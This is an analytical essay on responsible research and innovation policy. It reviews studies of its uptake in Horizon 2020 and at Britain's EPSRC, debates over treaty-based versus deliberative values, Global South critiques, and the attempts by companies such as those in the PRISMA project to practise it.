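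Keyword counts are a crude measure of how research teams behave. Project objectives briefly state what a team wants to discover or build, so a team that has to publish openly anyway has little reason to mention open access there. Another team might use all the right words without acting on them. The counts are better evidence of what applicants thought would win a grant. On that point they fit the documents well, because evaluators rarely gave credit for RRI and applicants therefore rarely wrote about it.

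*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at eight of the programme's 19 parts, using documents and 112 interviews.

| Where RRI appeared | Part of Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | European Research Council; nuclear research |
| Some elements in projects only | Industrial technologies |
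| General wording in the work programme only | Support for countries with weaker research systems |
| Work programmes, calls and projects, but not evaluation criteria | Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships; environment; security |
| Every level, including evaluation criteria | Food and agriculture |

The interviews show that documents could mention ethics or public engagement even when practice fell well short. In the fellowship programme, one evaluator had never been properly told that a separate ethics review existed, and applicants treated the ethics table as boxes to fill in. In security research, project teams spoke of engaging "citizens" but meant public authorities, professional users and industry.

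Food and agriculture was the exception, but RRI may not be the reason. That programme already encouraged researchers to work with farmers, companies and campaign groups, and interviewees thought this had aligned it with parts of RRI from the outset. Even there, ethics was usually limited to consent forms, privacy policies and data management plans. Researchers rarely discussed the ethics of owning plant genes, for example. When one interviewee tried to introduce RRI, colleagues reacted with hostility and seemed to be asking, "Do you mean that we have been irresponsible so far?"

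Tabarés and colleagues sorted the obstacles using a scheme from a 2021 book by Wittrock and others, which came out of RRI-Practice, an EU-funded study of research organisations. Structural barriers are missing skills, money and incentives. Cultural barriers are conflicts with people's beliefs about what good science is. Interchange barriers arise between organisations, for example when nobody has a clear mandate or a company wants to keep its results secret. Novitzky and colleagues cite RRI-Practice's 2019 policy recommendations when they argue that unclear definitions and rival goals, such as scientific excellence and economic value, stopped RRI from becoming a policy aim in its own right.

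The barriers call for different remedies, and NewHoRRIzon mostly proposed structural ones. *The EU promotes responsible research and innovation in principle*, a policy brief from IHS, the Vienna institute that coordinated the project, recommends that every applicant submit an RRI supplement and budget for RRI activities, and that evaluators judge the result. The brief reports "great eagerness" among the hundreds of participants in the project's workshops, and concludes that the main obstacle was the Commission's strategy for putting RRI into practice.

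That conclusion goes further than the evidence. People who give up their time for a workshop on RRI are likely to be keen on it. At the European Research Council, which had a budget of 13 billion euros and funded research on scientific excellence alone, several interviewees understood what RRI would require of them and did not want it. They thought it would dilute the council's guiding principle and bring politics into basic research. Novitzky and colleagues complain that when a policy like this fails, people often question its values instead of its implementation. But a study of where RRI appears cannot show whether the values or the implementation was at fault.

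### What the monitoring projects counted

The Commission also paid for two projects to track RRI across Europe: MoRRI, from 2014 to 2018, and its successor SUPER MoRRI, from 2019 to 2023. MoRRI's final report, *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018), explains that the team started with more than 36 indicators for the six keys. After statistical analysis, the team kept 25, in 11 groups, and used them to sort EU countries into four clusters. Nine countries, including Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, generally scored above average. Eight others, including Austria, Ireland and Greece, scored below average on most of the indicator groups.

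The results for gender equality show how hard such scores are to interpret. MoRRI measured both the position of women in research and institutions' efforts to improve it. Poland, Bulgaria, the Baltic states and several of their neighbours scored particularly well on women's position but badly on institutional efforts. Peter and colleagues suggest that institutions there may have seen no problem and therefore no need to act. If so, these countries would rank low on a count of equality plans because they have less of the problem the plans are meant to solve.

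Indicators based on policies also fail to show whether the policies have any effect. Adopting a policy may be a necessary first step, but it is also the easiest one. When a law requires every university to have an ethics committee or an equality plan, the score jumps and then stays the same, whether or not the committee ever changes a project. SUPER MoRRI still relied partly on this kind of evidence, since its study of research organisations recorded whether their policies and strategies covered gender equality, open science, public engagement, research ethics and their wider contribution to society.

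MoRRI collected answers from more than 3,100 researchers about the benefits of responsible research and innovation (Bührer, Lindner and colleagues, 2017, *Report on the Researchers’ Survey*). The scientific benefits that stood out were greater visibility in the research community and new research topics. Among economic benefits, researchers ranked the faster spread of knowledge first, followed by the stimulation of innovation. The social benefits they reported most often were growing interest in science and better courses for students.

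These gains are modest, and several go mainly to researchers. None resembles the change of direction that RRI's founders wanted. The evidence for them is also the opinion of people judging their own activities. Peter and colleagues recognise this, and urge future projects to link observable benefits to particular activities instead of only measuring perceived benefits.

Novitzky and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that a vast majority of researchers with Horizon 2020 grants had not heard of RRI. But the survey also included researchers without EU grants, and Peter and colleagues report that those with EU grants knew the concept better, expected more benefits from it and did more of the related activities. Awareness among grant holders was therefore probably higher than the overall figure. The grants may have spread the idea, but researchers who already liked public engagement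 may also have been more likely to apply.

SUPER MoRRI ran a larger survey, of 4,180 researchers in 277 organisations. *SUPER MoRRI Final Report* (Lindner, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for each of several kinds of people outside academia, about two thirds of researchers had worked with them in at least a few projects. The charts behind this claim are marked as covering 122 responses, about 3 per cent of the sample, so although the result looks much better than NewHoRRIzon's, it is weak evidence about European research as a whole. Working with a company or public agency is also common in applied research, and researchers can do it without giving the partner any say over the project's direction.

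### Inside a British funder

The British evidence is more detailed, because EPSRC, which adopted the AREA framework in 2013, let researchers search its internal records. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, examined 299 funding calls from 2013 to 2017 and every application from April 2009 to February 2017. They also interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics. Two of the four authors, Owen and Macnaghten, were evaluating their own framework.

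Of the EPSRC calls for proposals studied, 58, or 19 per cent, mentioned responsible innovation. The share rose from 5 per cent in 2013 to about a third from 2015 onward. In 2015 a short paragraph pointing to the framework became part of the standard text for calls, and most of the later mentions were of this kind and asked nothing further of applicants. Across the five years, 18 per cent of the calls that mentioned responsible innovation told applicants to build it into their projects. Only two calls linked it to how EPSRC would judge the proposals.

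No more than 1.5 per cent of applications to EPSRC mentioned responsible innovation in any year. Only eight applications in which researchers chose their own topic mentioned it during the whole period, and EPSRC funded two of them. Of the funded projects that mentioned it, 81 per cent by value were in quantum technology, doctoral training or synthetic biology, where EPSRC had strongly encouraged or required it.

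Doctoral training was supposed to be a strength, but few of EPSRC's training centres reported teaching responsible innovation. In 2013 EPSRC encouraged applicants for its new centres to include responsible innovation, and it funded 115 centres. At the end of 2016 it asked them all what they were doing to help students think about the wider ethical issues in their work. Nine in ten described something related to ethics, but only four (3.5 per cent) reported training in responsible innovation along the lines of the framework. The centres had 100 words to reply, so some may have left things out. Owen and colleagues also accept that researchers may do similar work under another name, which a keyword search would miss.

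Encouragement had achieved very little, and EPSRC seems to have drawn the same conclusion. The team gave EPSRC an internal report in April 2018. In that year's call for new centres, EPSRC made the training compulsory for all students and required centres to show that they had committed resources to it. It funded 75 centres on those terms in early 2019. The study ended before the team could assess what the students learned.

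### What universities reward

Owen and colleagues attribute the low response from academics to competing "institutional logics", a term from organisational sociology for the rewards, rules and habits that define good work in an institution. They describe three in British universities. In the oldest, good academics work independently and follow their own questions, so a funder that asks about the purpose of their research appears to be interfering. In the second, good research produces economic growth and useful products, so anything that might slow innovation is seen as a drawback. In the third, the university is a competitive organisation whose managers measure staff performance, and responsible innovation counts for almost nothing in those measurements.

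Responsible innovation added another duty to these logics without replacing any of them, at a time when academics already felt overloaded. Interviewees said it could even be a risk for junior researchers, because it took time away from the work that would get them promoted. Yet they also thought doctoral students and junior staff were the most open to the idea.

Universities found ways to comply without changing much. Some relabelled what they already did, such as safety checks, ethics approval or public lectures, as responsible innovation. Interviewees called this a "lack of imagination". Organisational sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a related habit, in which an organisation adopts a policy to satisfy an outside body but keeps it separate from its daily work. This can also happen within a project, and one person interviewed for the Horizon 2020 research wondered whether the people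 in charge of a project's "responsible research" tasks ever spoke to the rest of the team.

EPSRC had similar trouble. A few committed staff and academics had got the policy adopted, with help from an advisory group on social issues. EPSRC later disbanded the group, and its delivery plan for 2016 to 2019 mentioned responsible innovation once, briefly. Meanwhile, the government wanted publicly funded research to raise productivity and growth. The 2019 delivery plan gave the subject much more space, but interviewees had warned that progress could easily stall if a few individuals left.

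This account of competing logics is persuasive, but much of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that applicants wrote about responsible innovation only when a call required it. Britain's experience with research "impact" is consistent with this. In 2014 the national assessment of university research began to judge the economic and social effects of research, with funding at stake, and universities produced accounts of those effects. Owen and colleagues want the assessment to cover responsible innovation as well.

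Requiring grant applicants to write about responsibility would certainly get universities' attention, but it is less clear whether it would improve their research. Applicants also had to write about impact, and interviewees said that nobody seriously questioned what they wrote. Unless reviewers have the expertise to challenge what applicants write about responsibility, a new requirement could produce a lot of well-written text without improving the research. One EPSRC official thought the funder was unlikely to bring in a social scientist to review what was usually a small part of a proposal.

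Owen and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The harsher is that the policy failed. The one they prefer is that institutions are still working out what responsible innovation means, and that resistance is part of that process. They point out that the impact policy took about a decade to take hold, with money and sanctions behind it, which was a fair reason for patience in 2020. But if resistance, relabelling and indifference all count as stages of an unfinished process, no result could show that the policy had failed.

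### Why the effects are hard to measure

All of these studies measure uptake. None can show whether research that adopted responsible innovation turned out better for the public, which is difficult to determine for several reasons.

One problem is the lack of a comparison group. The Commission made RRI a theme for the whole of Horizon 2020, so no part of the programme was deliberately left without it. Peter and colleagues compared institutions and found that people whose institutions supported RRI, for example with dedicated staff, practised more of it. But personal motivation was also among the most important influences. Motivated researchers may choose supportive universities, or they may press their own university to adopt a policy, which would make the policy partly a result of their enthusiasm. The laboratory studies have the same weakness, because their participants volunteered.

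Another difficulty is that people disagree about what would count as success. Lindner and colleagues describe three stories that people tell about RRI. In the first, science and technology are a runaway train, and RRI provides the brakes and the track switches. In the second, the train is heading the right way but distrustful citizens are slowing it down, and RRI clears the track. In the third, researchers and the rest of society are tangled together and need to collaborate better. Someone who believes the first story would count an abandoned project as a success, while someone who believes the second would count it as a failure. If an evaluator adds up "benefits" without choosing between the stories, readers will interpret the total differently.

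The benefit may also be a harm that never happens. Suppose engineers designing sensors for frail people at home talk to some of them, learn that they hate being filmed, and replace the camera with a pressure mat. Nobody will record the absence of leaked footage as a benefit, because nobody can know that the camera would have caused a leak. The cost of the consultation, however, will be in the project accounts. Harm can also take decades to appear, as it did with CFCs, while most evaluations finish within a few years of the grant.

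Lindner and colleagues conclude that definitive claims about cause and effect are impossible in systems with so many people, processes and delays. This is probably right for a single project, but it is too pessimistic about groups of projects. A doctor cannot identify which patient a vaccine saved from illness, but researchers can estimate how many cases it prevented by comparing people who received it with people who did not.

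### What a convincing test would look like

A funder could use this method. It could, for example, select 200 projects in the usual way, then draw lots to decide which 100 receive serious support for responsible innovation: money, time, a trained adviser and a budget for involving people outside the project. The others would follow the ordinary rules and could have the support later. Before the draw, every team would write down its aims, main design choices and what might lead it to change them.

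Assessors who did not know which teams had received support would review each team's work after two years and again after five or ten. They could look for features the team had altered, uses it had ruled out, and problems it had found while they were still easy to fix. They would also need to record drawbacks, including delays and useful work that the team abandoned through excessive caution. People likely to be affected by the technology, rather than the researchers or the adviser, should judge whether the changes were improvements.

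Such a trial would have flaws. Teams in the two groups might talk to each other, and assessors might guess who had received the support. Serious harms are rare, so 200 projects would be far too few to show a difference in how often they occur. The trial could show whether support changes decisions and whether outsiders approve of the changes. Deciding whether the public would benefit would still require judgement, but that judgement would be based on known changes to real projects, which no existing study provides.

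Funders have already missed good opportunities to test whether their requirements affect research. When EPSRC made training compulsory for its 75 new doctoral centres, it could have introduced the requirement in half of them first and compared the later research of students in the two halves. Answers to UKRI's new application question on ethics and RRI will show what applicants say they intend to do, but if everyone gets the question at once, there will again be no comparison group. UKRI could still choose at random which of its funded projects get help to carry out their plans.

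## Who decides what counts as public benefit?

Even after a well-run trial, somebody would have to judge whether a changed project was better for the public, and supporters of responsible innovation disagree about who that should be. Ruggiu (2018), in *The European Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes two tendencies. Some supporters, like von Schomberg, want values taken from law to guide research from the start. Others, including Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, expect values to come out of discussion among the people involved. Ruggiu acknowledges that most real projects mix the two, but the two approaches may lead a funder to choose different projects.

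### Values from a treaty

Some philosophers of technology have argued that scientists and citizens should work out the common good together. Von Schomberg found this attractive but unworkable, because modern societies contain communities with competing ideas of a good life. The EU's member states, however, had already agreed on a list of aims in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union, including a "highly competitive social market economy", full employment, a better environment and solidarity between generations. Von Schomberg calls these aims "normative anchor points" and thinks they give public funders a legitimate basis for deciding what research should achieve.

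This approach is attractive mainly because elected governments negotiated and ratified the treaty, a mandate that no citizens' panel has for its conclusions. Fundamental rights also protect people who would lose a vote. Ruggiu compares the dispute to one in legal philosophy between Jeremy Waldron, who defended democratic procedure, and Ronald Dworkin, who wanted constitutional rights to limit what majorities can do. By Dworkin's reasoning, a meeting of worried relatives could not vote away the privacy of the frail person whose home they want to monitor.

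Treaty values are more useful for ruling projects out than for ranking the ones that remain. Sensors for frail people would serve quality of life and solidarity between generations, while cleaner buses would serve health and the environment. Either might make European industry more competitive. The treaty has no rule for weighing these aims against each other. It also aims to promote "scientific and technological advance", so supporters of almost any competent project can claim that it serves at least one treaty aim. Conflicts can also arise within a single value. Ruggiu notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats health both as an individual right and as a public objective, and officials who pursue the objective may come into conflict with the right.

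Von Schomberg's own examples show how much the treaty leaves open. He reports that the Netherlands allowed public swimming pools to identify visitors by biometrics such as fingerprints, while France prohibited it, although both had signed the same treaties. He accepts that the limits of acceptable risk and acceptable intrusion on privacy are "essentially political" and that the public should debate them.

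Von Schomberg's version therefore needs discussion when the choice becomes difficult. He seems comfortable with this, saying in an interview with Elephant in the Lab, *René von Schomberg on Responsible Innovation and its dimension of societal impact*, that innovation policy should be both "value-driven and deliberative". Consistent with this view, EU law requires policy makers to maintain a regular dialogue with civil society, as de Saille (2015) notes in *Innovating Innovation*.

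### Values from a discussion

Owen and colleagues wanted democratic control over the purposes of research. Owen later wrote that their framework defined a process but not its underlying values, which would vary with the culture and the technology. An open process leaves room for concerns that treaties omit, and it can produce a ranking of priorities. Von Schomberg himself praises a British example from 2008, in which a research council asked members of the public about six possible uses of nanotechnology in healthcare. They were clear about which mattered most, and the council used their answers to shape a call for proposals.

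The participants could rank uses of nanotechnology, but the council had already decided to spend the money on nanotechnology. Whoever sets the question strongly influences the answer, as the SPICE discussions showed. Organisers may also have a preferred result, and a government that regards public scepticism as the problem is unlikely to treat it as a reason to stop. openDemocracy quotes the British government's science strategy for 2004 to 2014, which called for early debate so that technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism".

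The choice of participants matters just as much. De Saille (2014), in *Dis-inviting the Unruly Public*, asks whom the European Commission has in mind when it invites "the public" to take part. RRI's supporters imagined scientists, companies and academics working with "enlightened policymakers and informed citizens" toward shared goals. A protester who wants to stop a field trial does not fit easily into that group, yet protesters did more than any invited panel to change European policy on GM crops.

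Inviting everybody to decide creates other difficulties. The American politician Eric Cantor ran a website called YouCut, where people voted on which federal programmes to end. Cantor had complained about public money for research on video games. Von Schomberg asks whether people would have voted against such research had they known that surgeons would one day use gaming technology. The question is fair, but expert reviewers could not have known about that use either.

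Ruggiu identifies a more basic weakness. If values come only from discussion, nobody can say in advance what responsible conduct would be, and it is hard to criticise an unfair decision reached through the right procedure.

### A potato that passed the test

In 2010 the EU authorised the chemical company BASF to grow a potato genetically modified to produce starch for industry. It was only the second GM crop approved for cultivation in the EU, after a maize in 1998. Regulators had accepted that it was safe. An official applying Article 3 could have found further reasons to support it, including competitiveness and technological advance, and no obvious reason to forbid it.

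BASF also consulted campaign groups at length, and in January 2012 it announced that it would not market the potato, even though the product had passed the EU's legal test. Von Schomberg, the best-known advocate of treaty values, thought this much closer to responsible innovation than the conduct of the American company Monsanto, which had brought GM soya to Europe in the 1990s and tried to present it as an accomplished fact.

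The example is imperfect. The authorisation addressed safety, not every aim in the treaty, BASF had commercial reasons to withdraw, and the campaign groups were unelected. In an October 2010 survey, 61 per cent of Europeans said GM food made them uneasy.

Still, public discussions of GM crops help explain why the two approaches diverge. In *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?*, Smallman (2017) found that British participants talked about whether people had the right to alter nature, who would profit and where the technology might lead. The report of a 2002 discussion includes the view that GM "violates natural law for economic gain". The treaty protects the environment but doesn't mention naturalness. An official would have to either treat the objection as a claim about environmental risk, which the regulators had already considered, or ignore it.

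It isn't obvious which answer was right. Many people's sense of what is natural is a weak reason to stop a farmer from growing a safe crop for a starch factory, though concern about who profits is a better reason.

### Where are the politics?

Who has the power to act on a treaty or a discussion may matter more than the choice between them. Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, argues that supporters of responsible innovation have paid too little attention to this power. They describe people becoming responsive to one another but say little about what happens when one person's gain is another's loss. In real meetings, people bargain, withhold information and try to keep awkward subjects off the agenda.

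He also argues that holding a discussion is itself a political choice. Someone who thinks economic growth is the main public benefit, or that elected governments should settle such matters, is at a disadvantage from the start. The group also has no authority to enforce its conclusions, and the politicians who have that authority tend not to give it up.

His case study is NanoSoc, a project that began in 2006 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Social scientists ran it with researchers from two nanotechnology institutes. Scientists, interest groups and citizens discussed which developments in nanotechnology were likely, then which were desirable. Nanoscientists and people from industry hoped to influence government policy, while the social scientists cared more about the exchange of views. Several participants assumed that the public mainly needed educating. The organisers responded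 to these tensions by appealing for cooperation, without much success.

According to van Oudheusden, the project had "no tangible effect" on strategic decisions at either institute, although nobody did a formal follow-up study. He partly blames the organisers' belief that including more views would produce better decisions. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that neither institute had to act on the results.

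As remedies, he suggests that participants negotiate the terms of the discussion before it starts and say what they stand to gain or lose. Researchers could also record the meetings and show participants how they treated each other, though people who know they are being analysed may become more guarded. His most useful suggestion is to connect such projects to formal politics, where somebody has a mandate to decide. He also tells supporters to learn some political skill and show results that policy makers can use in the short term. This could help them survive but also push them toward projects that policy makers already like.

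### Should people have to agree?

Van Oudheusden draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that every collective settlement involves power and exclusion. If she is right, a report of consensus may hide who lost. It would be more honest to record which disagreements remain, who holds each position and what might change their minds, and this would also help the person making the decision. For example, a company that learned its critics objected to altering nature would know that another safety study was unlikely to persuade them.

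People also take part in politics in different ways. Van Oudheusden cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who distinguishes people who listen to their opponents and question their own assumptions from people who mobilise supporters for a cause. Mutz thinks listening and mobilising probably don't mix well, since passion for a cause discourages listening. The SPICE workshops brought together listeners, while the open letter came from mobilisers. A funder that hears only from workshops will underestimate how strongly some people feel.

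Lasting disagreement is also a problem, because it tends to favour whoever benefits from delay, such as the opponents of a crop that needs approval or a company that can keep selling its product while others argue. Somebody eventually has to decide. ARIA publishes its committee's advice alongside the chief executive's reply, which allows for both disagreement and a decision.

RRI's founders have replied that it was a political project from the start, intended to change who directs innovation. Looking back after ten years, they also asked whether RRI should always aim for agreement or should sometimes encourage dissent. Their reply is a reasonable defence of their intentions but only partly answers the criticism. Van Oudheusden also saw RRI as an attempt to change the political order, but he complained that its supporters presented it as a matter of good procedure and so were badly prepared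 for opposition. RRI's later defeat in Brussels suggests that his complaint had some merit.

### What became of the public's views

Britain has held enough public dialogues for researchers to look for a pattern. *The future of science governance* (Macnaghten and Chilvers, 2014) lists the purposes of science first among people's concerns, and its comparison of dialogues supplied the questions in Stilgoe and colleagues' framework. Smallman examined whether such concerns reached the government. She used 18 reports of public dialogues held between 2002 and 2011, on subjects from stem cells to geoengineering, along with 12 expert reports and 11 policy documents on similar subjects. Software grouped words that tended to occur together, and Smallman interpreted the groups by going back to the texts.

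The public participants broadly supported new science, especially in medicine. But they expected every technology to bring problems as well as benefits, and they saw industry as necessary but likely to pull research in the wrong direction. Smallman calls this outlook "contingent progress". The experts and policy makers treated ethical issues as separate from the technology and thought more research could resolve them, a view Smallman calls "science to the rescue".

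In a dispute over embryos that combine human and animal material, members of the public asked whether it was morally right to create them. Policy documents replaced this question with a legal one that also needed an answer: whether the embryos were human in law, which would determine which regulator was in charge.

Smallman concludes that the public's views had very little impact on policy, but the method can't fully establish this. Similar language doesn't prove influence, and a government might accept a recommendation but describe it in its own words. Expert reports often put ethics in a separate chapter, which would by itself lead the software to group the ethical words together. The dialogue reports are also summaries, so the organisers had already filtered what people said.

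Interviews with national policy makers also support the argument. Smallman used them in *'Nothing to do with the science'* (2020) to argue that belief in science as a rescuer influences how policy makers hear the public and whose expertise they consider legitimate. The policy documents support the argument too. In the embryo case, a parliamentary committee said it had seen no conclusive evidence of the true state of public opinion. It is fair to doubt that small panels represent the public, but the experts were not representative either.

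The 2008 nanotechnology dialogue shows that such dialogues can influence decisions. The research council wanted to know how to divide a particular sum of money and had not yet decided. Many other dialogues produced general views on a whole field, and no single official was responsible for acting on them.

### Whose problems?

Responsible innovation has spread beyond the EU. Norway's research council made RRI a central and funded part of Digital Life, its biotechnology programme, and the Chinese government included responsible innovation in its national science plan from 2016. Neither country is bound by Article 3, so their officials need another source of values. Norway can draw on its strong traditions of public consultation. China's authorities restrict criticism of government policy, which makes it much harder to invite the public to question the purpose of a state research programme.

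In March 2014, researchers from Britain and the Brazilian state of São Paulo spent three days at the University of Campinas discussing whether responsible innovation suited other parts of the world. *Responsible innovation across borders* (Macnaghten, Owen and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Brazilian participant warned of "ideological coercion", meaning that Europeans might impose the idea without regard for local conditions. Another described a kind of intellectual neo-colonialism.

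They objected partly to the focus on emerging technologies. In Brazil, this might lead a funder to examine the next generation of biofuels, which would make little difference to most people's daily lives. Poverty and the state of the cities were more pressing. Macnaghten and colleagues also point out that many Brazilians work outside the formal economy, and organisers can easily miss them when listing stakeholders.

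Brazil's existing biofuel industry is their best example. Its supporters present ethanol from sugar cane as a model of sustainable innovation because its carbon emissions are fairly low. It would do well against the aims in Article 3. But there were concerns about the working conditions of cane cutters, and government support for ethanol had made the country more dependent on cars. This made it harder to promote other kinds of transport, when more than 1,000 cars were being added to São Paulo's roads every day.

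Public discussion might not have done better. A panel asked to choose between ethanol technologies could have given a sensible answer without mentioning buses. The workshop participants made a similar point about genetically modified insects. They wanted people to compare the insects with other ways of protecting crops, including ways that involve no new technology.

They had doubts about both sources of values. Some found universal lists such as the EU treaty too "thin" to capture what matters to people in a particular place. Some also questioned whether responsibility has to depend on public participation. Macnaghten and colleagues mention several alternatives from outside Europe. *Buen Vivir* ("living well"), a Latin American movement, seeks forms of development based on Indigenous traditions. The Indian scholar Anil Gupta has written about "innovations for the poor by the poor". These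 approaches start with people's own circumstances and only then turn to what kind of innovation, if any, would help.

The workshop was a gathering of only 24 academics, none of whom could speak for the cane cutters. Macnaghten and colleagues recognise that the global South varies widely. An idea's European origin is also a poor reason to reject it, since a cane cutter might well want an enforceable right to decent conditions, or a seat on the panel that awards research grants.

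Their criticism applies in Europe too. The British nanotechnology dialogue could not show whether people would rather have spent the money on something else. The Alzheimer's Society comes closer to asking that, because it consults patients and carers before anyone has chosen a technology.

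## Can companies practise it while they compete?

The Alzheimer's Society can let patients help choose its research partly because it has no product to sell. Companies bring most new technology to market and have to earn back what they spend before a rival undercuts them. In *Embedding RRI in competitive environments*, Alday, Arthur and colleagues sum up the tension with a line from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, "food first and then morality". Owen, a co-author, developed his own framework with a public funder. Verburg, Rook and Pesch, who study innovation at work, find RRI "almost invisible" in business.

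### Secrets, interests and surprises

Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, doubted that companies could do what the approach asks of them, and called the demand for transparency "highly naive". They argued that a company profits from knowing something its competitors don't, such as how to make a new material or where customers would pay more for an old one. Von Schomberg's definition calls for a "transparent" process, and outsiders can respond only to what they know. But a company that tells them everything also tells its competitors, and so loses the advantage that was going to repay its investment.

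The objection that companies need to keep secrets applies only to versions of responsible innovation that require full openness, and Stilgoe and colleagues' four dimensions do not require it. For example, engineers designing sensors to monitor frail people at home could tell those people what the sensors would record and who would see the data, while keeping the software secret. Some difficulty remains when the secret is the product idea itself, because a company can't ask the public about the product without revealing its plans.

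Blok and Lemmens also point out that companies can gain by keeping outsiders ignorant. A firm may claim features that its product doesn't yet have to attract investors or government support. This problem affects every version of the approach, because outsiders always depend partly on what the company tells them.

RRI's supporters wanted innovators to tackle grand challenges such as climate change. Blok and Lemmens class these as "wicked problems", a term from the 1970s for problems that have no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can say they are solved. People who define the problem differently will want different products. A chemical company can help if sustainability means replacing a raw material that is running out, but it may be part of what has to change if sustainability means changing the whole system of production. They argue that the more powerful participants tend to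 decide how the problem is defined, and therefore who counts as a suitable partner.

The participants do not share the financial risk either. Investors alone decide whether to fund a product, and they lose their money if it fails. Campaign groups have reason to keep their distance, because if they help design a product that later does harm, they share the blame and lose standing as critics.

This argument holds against every version of responsible innovation, and van Oudheusden found much the same problem in a publicly funded project. But it weakens the case for shared responsibility more than the case for listening, because a company can change a design after hearing from a campaigner who accepts no responsibility for the result.

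Finally, Blok and Lemmens argue that nobody can foresee the results of innovation well enough to answer for them. Many interested groups helped develop biofuels, which looked renewable, local and less polluting. Farmers then switched to growing crops for fuel, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. Blok and Lemmens apply the same reasoning to the accountability clause in the European nanotechnology code. They argue that either the clause would make researchers liable for effects nobody could have predicted, or it was meaningless.

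This objection applies to every version of responsible innovation, because none can guarantee a good outcome. But some effects can be foreseen. Land used to grow fuel can't also grow food, and a group that included people from grain-importing countries might well have pointed this out. Anticipation in Stilgoe and colleagues' sense doesn't depend on correct predictions, and a company can take responsibility for watching what its product does and correcting it. The biofuels case suggests a different limit. Even a producer that had foreseen the rise in food prices could not have prevented it alone, because its crops made up a tiny part of the market.

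### What companies have tried

In *Lessons for Responsible Innovation in the Business Context*, Lubberink, Blok and colleagues (2017) reviewed 72 empirical articles on business practice, dated from 1999 to 2015 and covering only the "global North". Studies of responsible innovation in business were so scarce that the team also included studies of social innovation, which aims to meet needs that governments and markets neglect, and sustainable innovation, which aims to reduce environmental damage. They used the articles to adapt the four dimensions to companies, treating deliberation separately from inclusion and adding knowledge management.

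The review therefore mostly describes what companies were already doing for other reasons, and these practices only partly overlapped with responsible innovation. In sustainable innovation, for example, companies seldom involved the public in thinking about the future. Lubberink and colleagues ended with unanswered questions, including how a firm can hold an honest dialogue without endangering its competitive advantage, and how it can involve people who oppose the product.

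The EU-funded PRISMA project tried RRI in eight companies in Britain, Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The companies ranged from small to large and worked on synthetic biology, nanotechnology, self-driving vehicles and internet-connected devices. *Learning to do responsible innovation in industry* (Van de Poel, Asveld and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project's staff began with ready-made RRI tools, which turned out to be of limited use. They made more progress by extending checks the companies already carried out, such as risk assessments.

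One of the companies was a family firm of about 50 people that made ecological cleaning agents and wanted to connect its dosing machines to the internet, which raised questions about customers' data. The chief executive thought the firm, with four people in research and development, was too small to organise a discussion, and worried that it might inform competitors. The PRISMA team tried to organise one with potential users instead, but it never took place because they showed little interest.

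A synthetic biology company was committed to transparency and had talked to think tanks and consumer organisations, but some campaign groups fiercely criticised the kind of product it made and refused to meet. The company was also struggling to make a profit from products it considered responsible. It eventually adopted a strategy that put profit ahead of public engagement and openness.

Both cases support Blok and Lemmens, but only in part. Confidentiality was one of four barriers that van de Poel and colleagues found across the companies. The others were a lack of money and staff, of evidence about what was at stake, and of trust. Secrecy made the cleaning company's chief executive hesitate, but the discussion failed because nobody came. The synthetic biology company was willing to be open, but openness brought it neither allies nor income.

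Engagement worked better when the participants needed something from each other. Another company wanted to use nanomaterials in skin products certified as organic, which might have alarmed customers. Developers, producers, retailers and certification bodies discussed the plan, and van de Poel and colleagues say this improved everyone's confidence in the product. But nearly all the participants had a commercial interest in reaching agreement, so the case offers little evidence of how a company would deal with determined opponents.

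In another project, one partner's commercial priorities made the products less sustainable than they could have been. The products' environmental effects, from raw materials to waste, were studied only at the end of development. The PRISMA team sensibly suggested doing such studies earlier, but the partner would still have had the same priorities.

All the companies endorsed a plan, or "roadmap", for making RRI part of product development. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because endorsing a plan is easy, the people reporting the success had run the project, and there was no comparison group. Van de Poel and colleagues are candid about the difficulties. They warn companies against using RRI to win trust, because campaign groups may see it as a tactic, and advise them to concentrate on being trustworthy and let others decide whether to trust them.

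### Can anyone measure it?

A reliable measure would let researchers compare many more firms. Choudhury (2024) built and tested a scale for firms based on four kinds of behaviour in a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, *Determinants and Consequences of Responsible Innovation*. When Choudhury used the scale to study business in an emerging market, firms that had come through an industrial disaster were more inclined to adopt responsible innovation, especially if their founders were women or well educated. Choudhury also reports that small firms short of resources could combine responsible innovation with low costs and do well socially, environmentally and financially.

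If that result holds up, it matters because lack of resources was one of PRISMA's barriers. But responsible behaviour may not explain the good performance, since a firm that is already doing well has more time to consult people, and a well-run firm may be good at both. Scales like this also usually rely on managers to rate their own companies, and managers have an obvious reason to be generous.

Verburg and colleagues developed a scale for individual employees and refined it with 244 respondents. Hoffmann (2025), in *Consumer-Perceived Responsible Innovation*, asks how consumers judge a developer's efforts, because managers and customers may disagree about what is responsible. Consumers' judgements are a useful check on managers' opinions of themselves, but they leave out people who are affected by a product without buying it, such as passers-by filmed by somebody else's camera.

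PRISMA took a more practical approach and helped companies choose their own indicators. Van de Poel and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may dismiss self-monitoring as window dressing, especially if a company publishes only the good results. But they think managers may learn more from an exercise they control. A company could use private reviews for learning and an outside auditor to check the claims it makes in public.

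### Is more innovation always better?

Blok and Lemmens also complained that writers on responsible innovation assume "innovation" means new technology for sale and take for granted that it is good. Yet new products destroy old jobs and skills, and some useful changes are hard to sell. A company can patent a genetically engineered seed, but it is much harder to build a business on a better way of combining crops or on persuading people to live more healthily.

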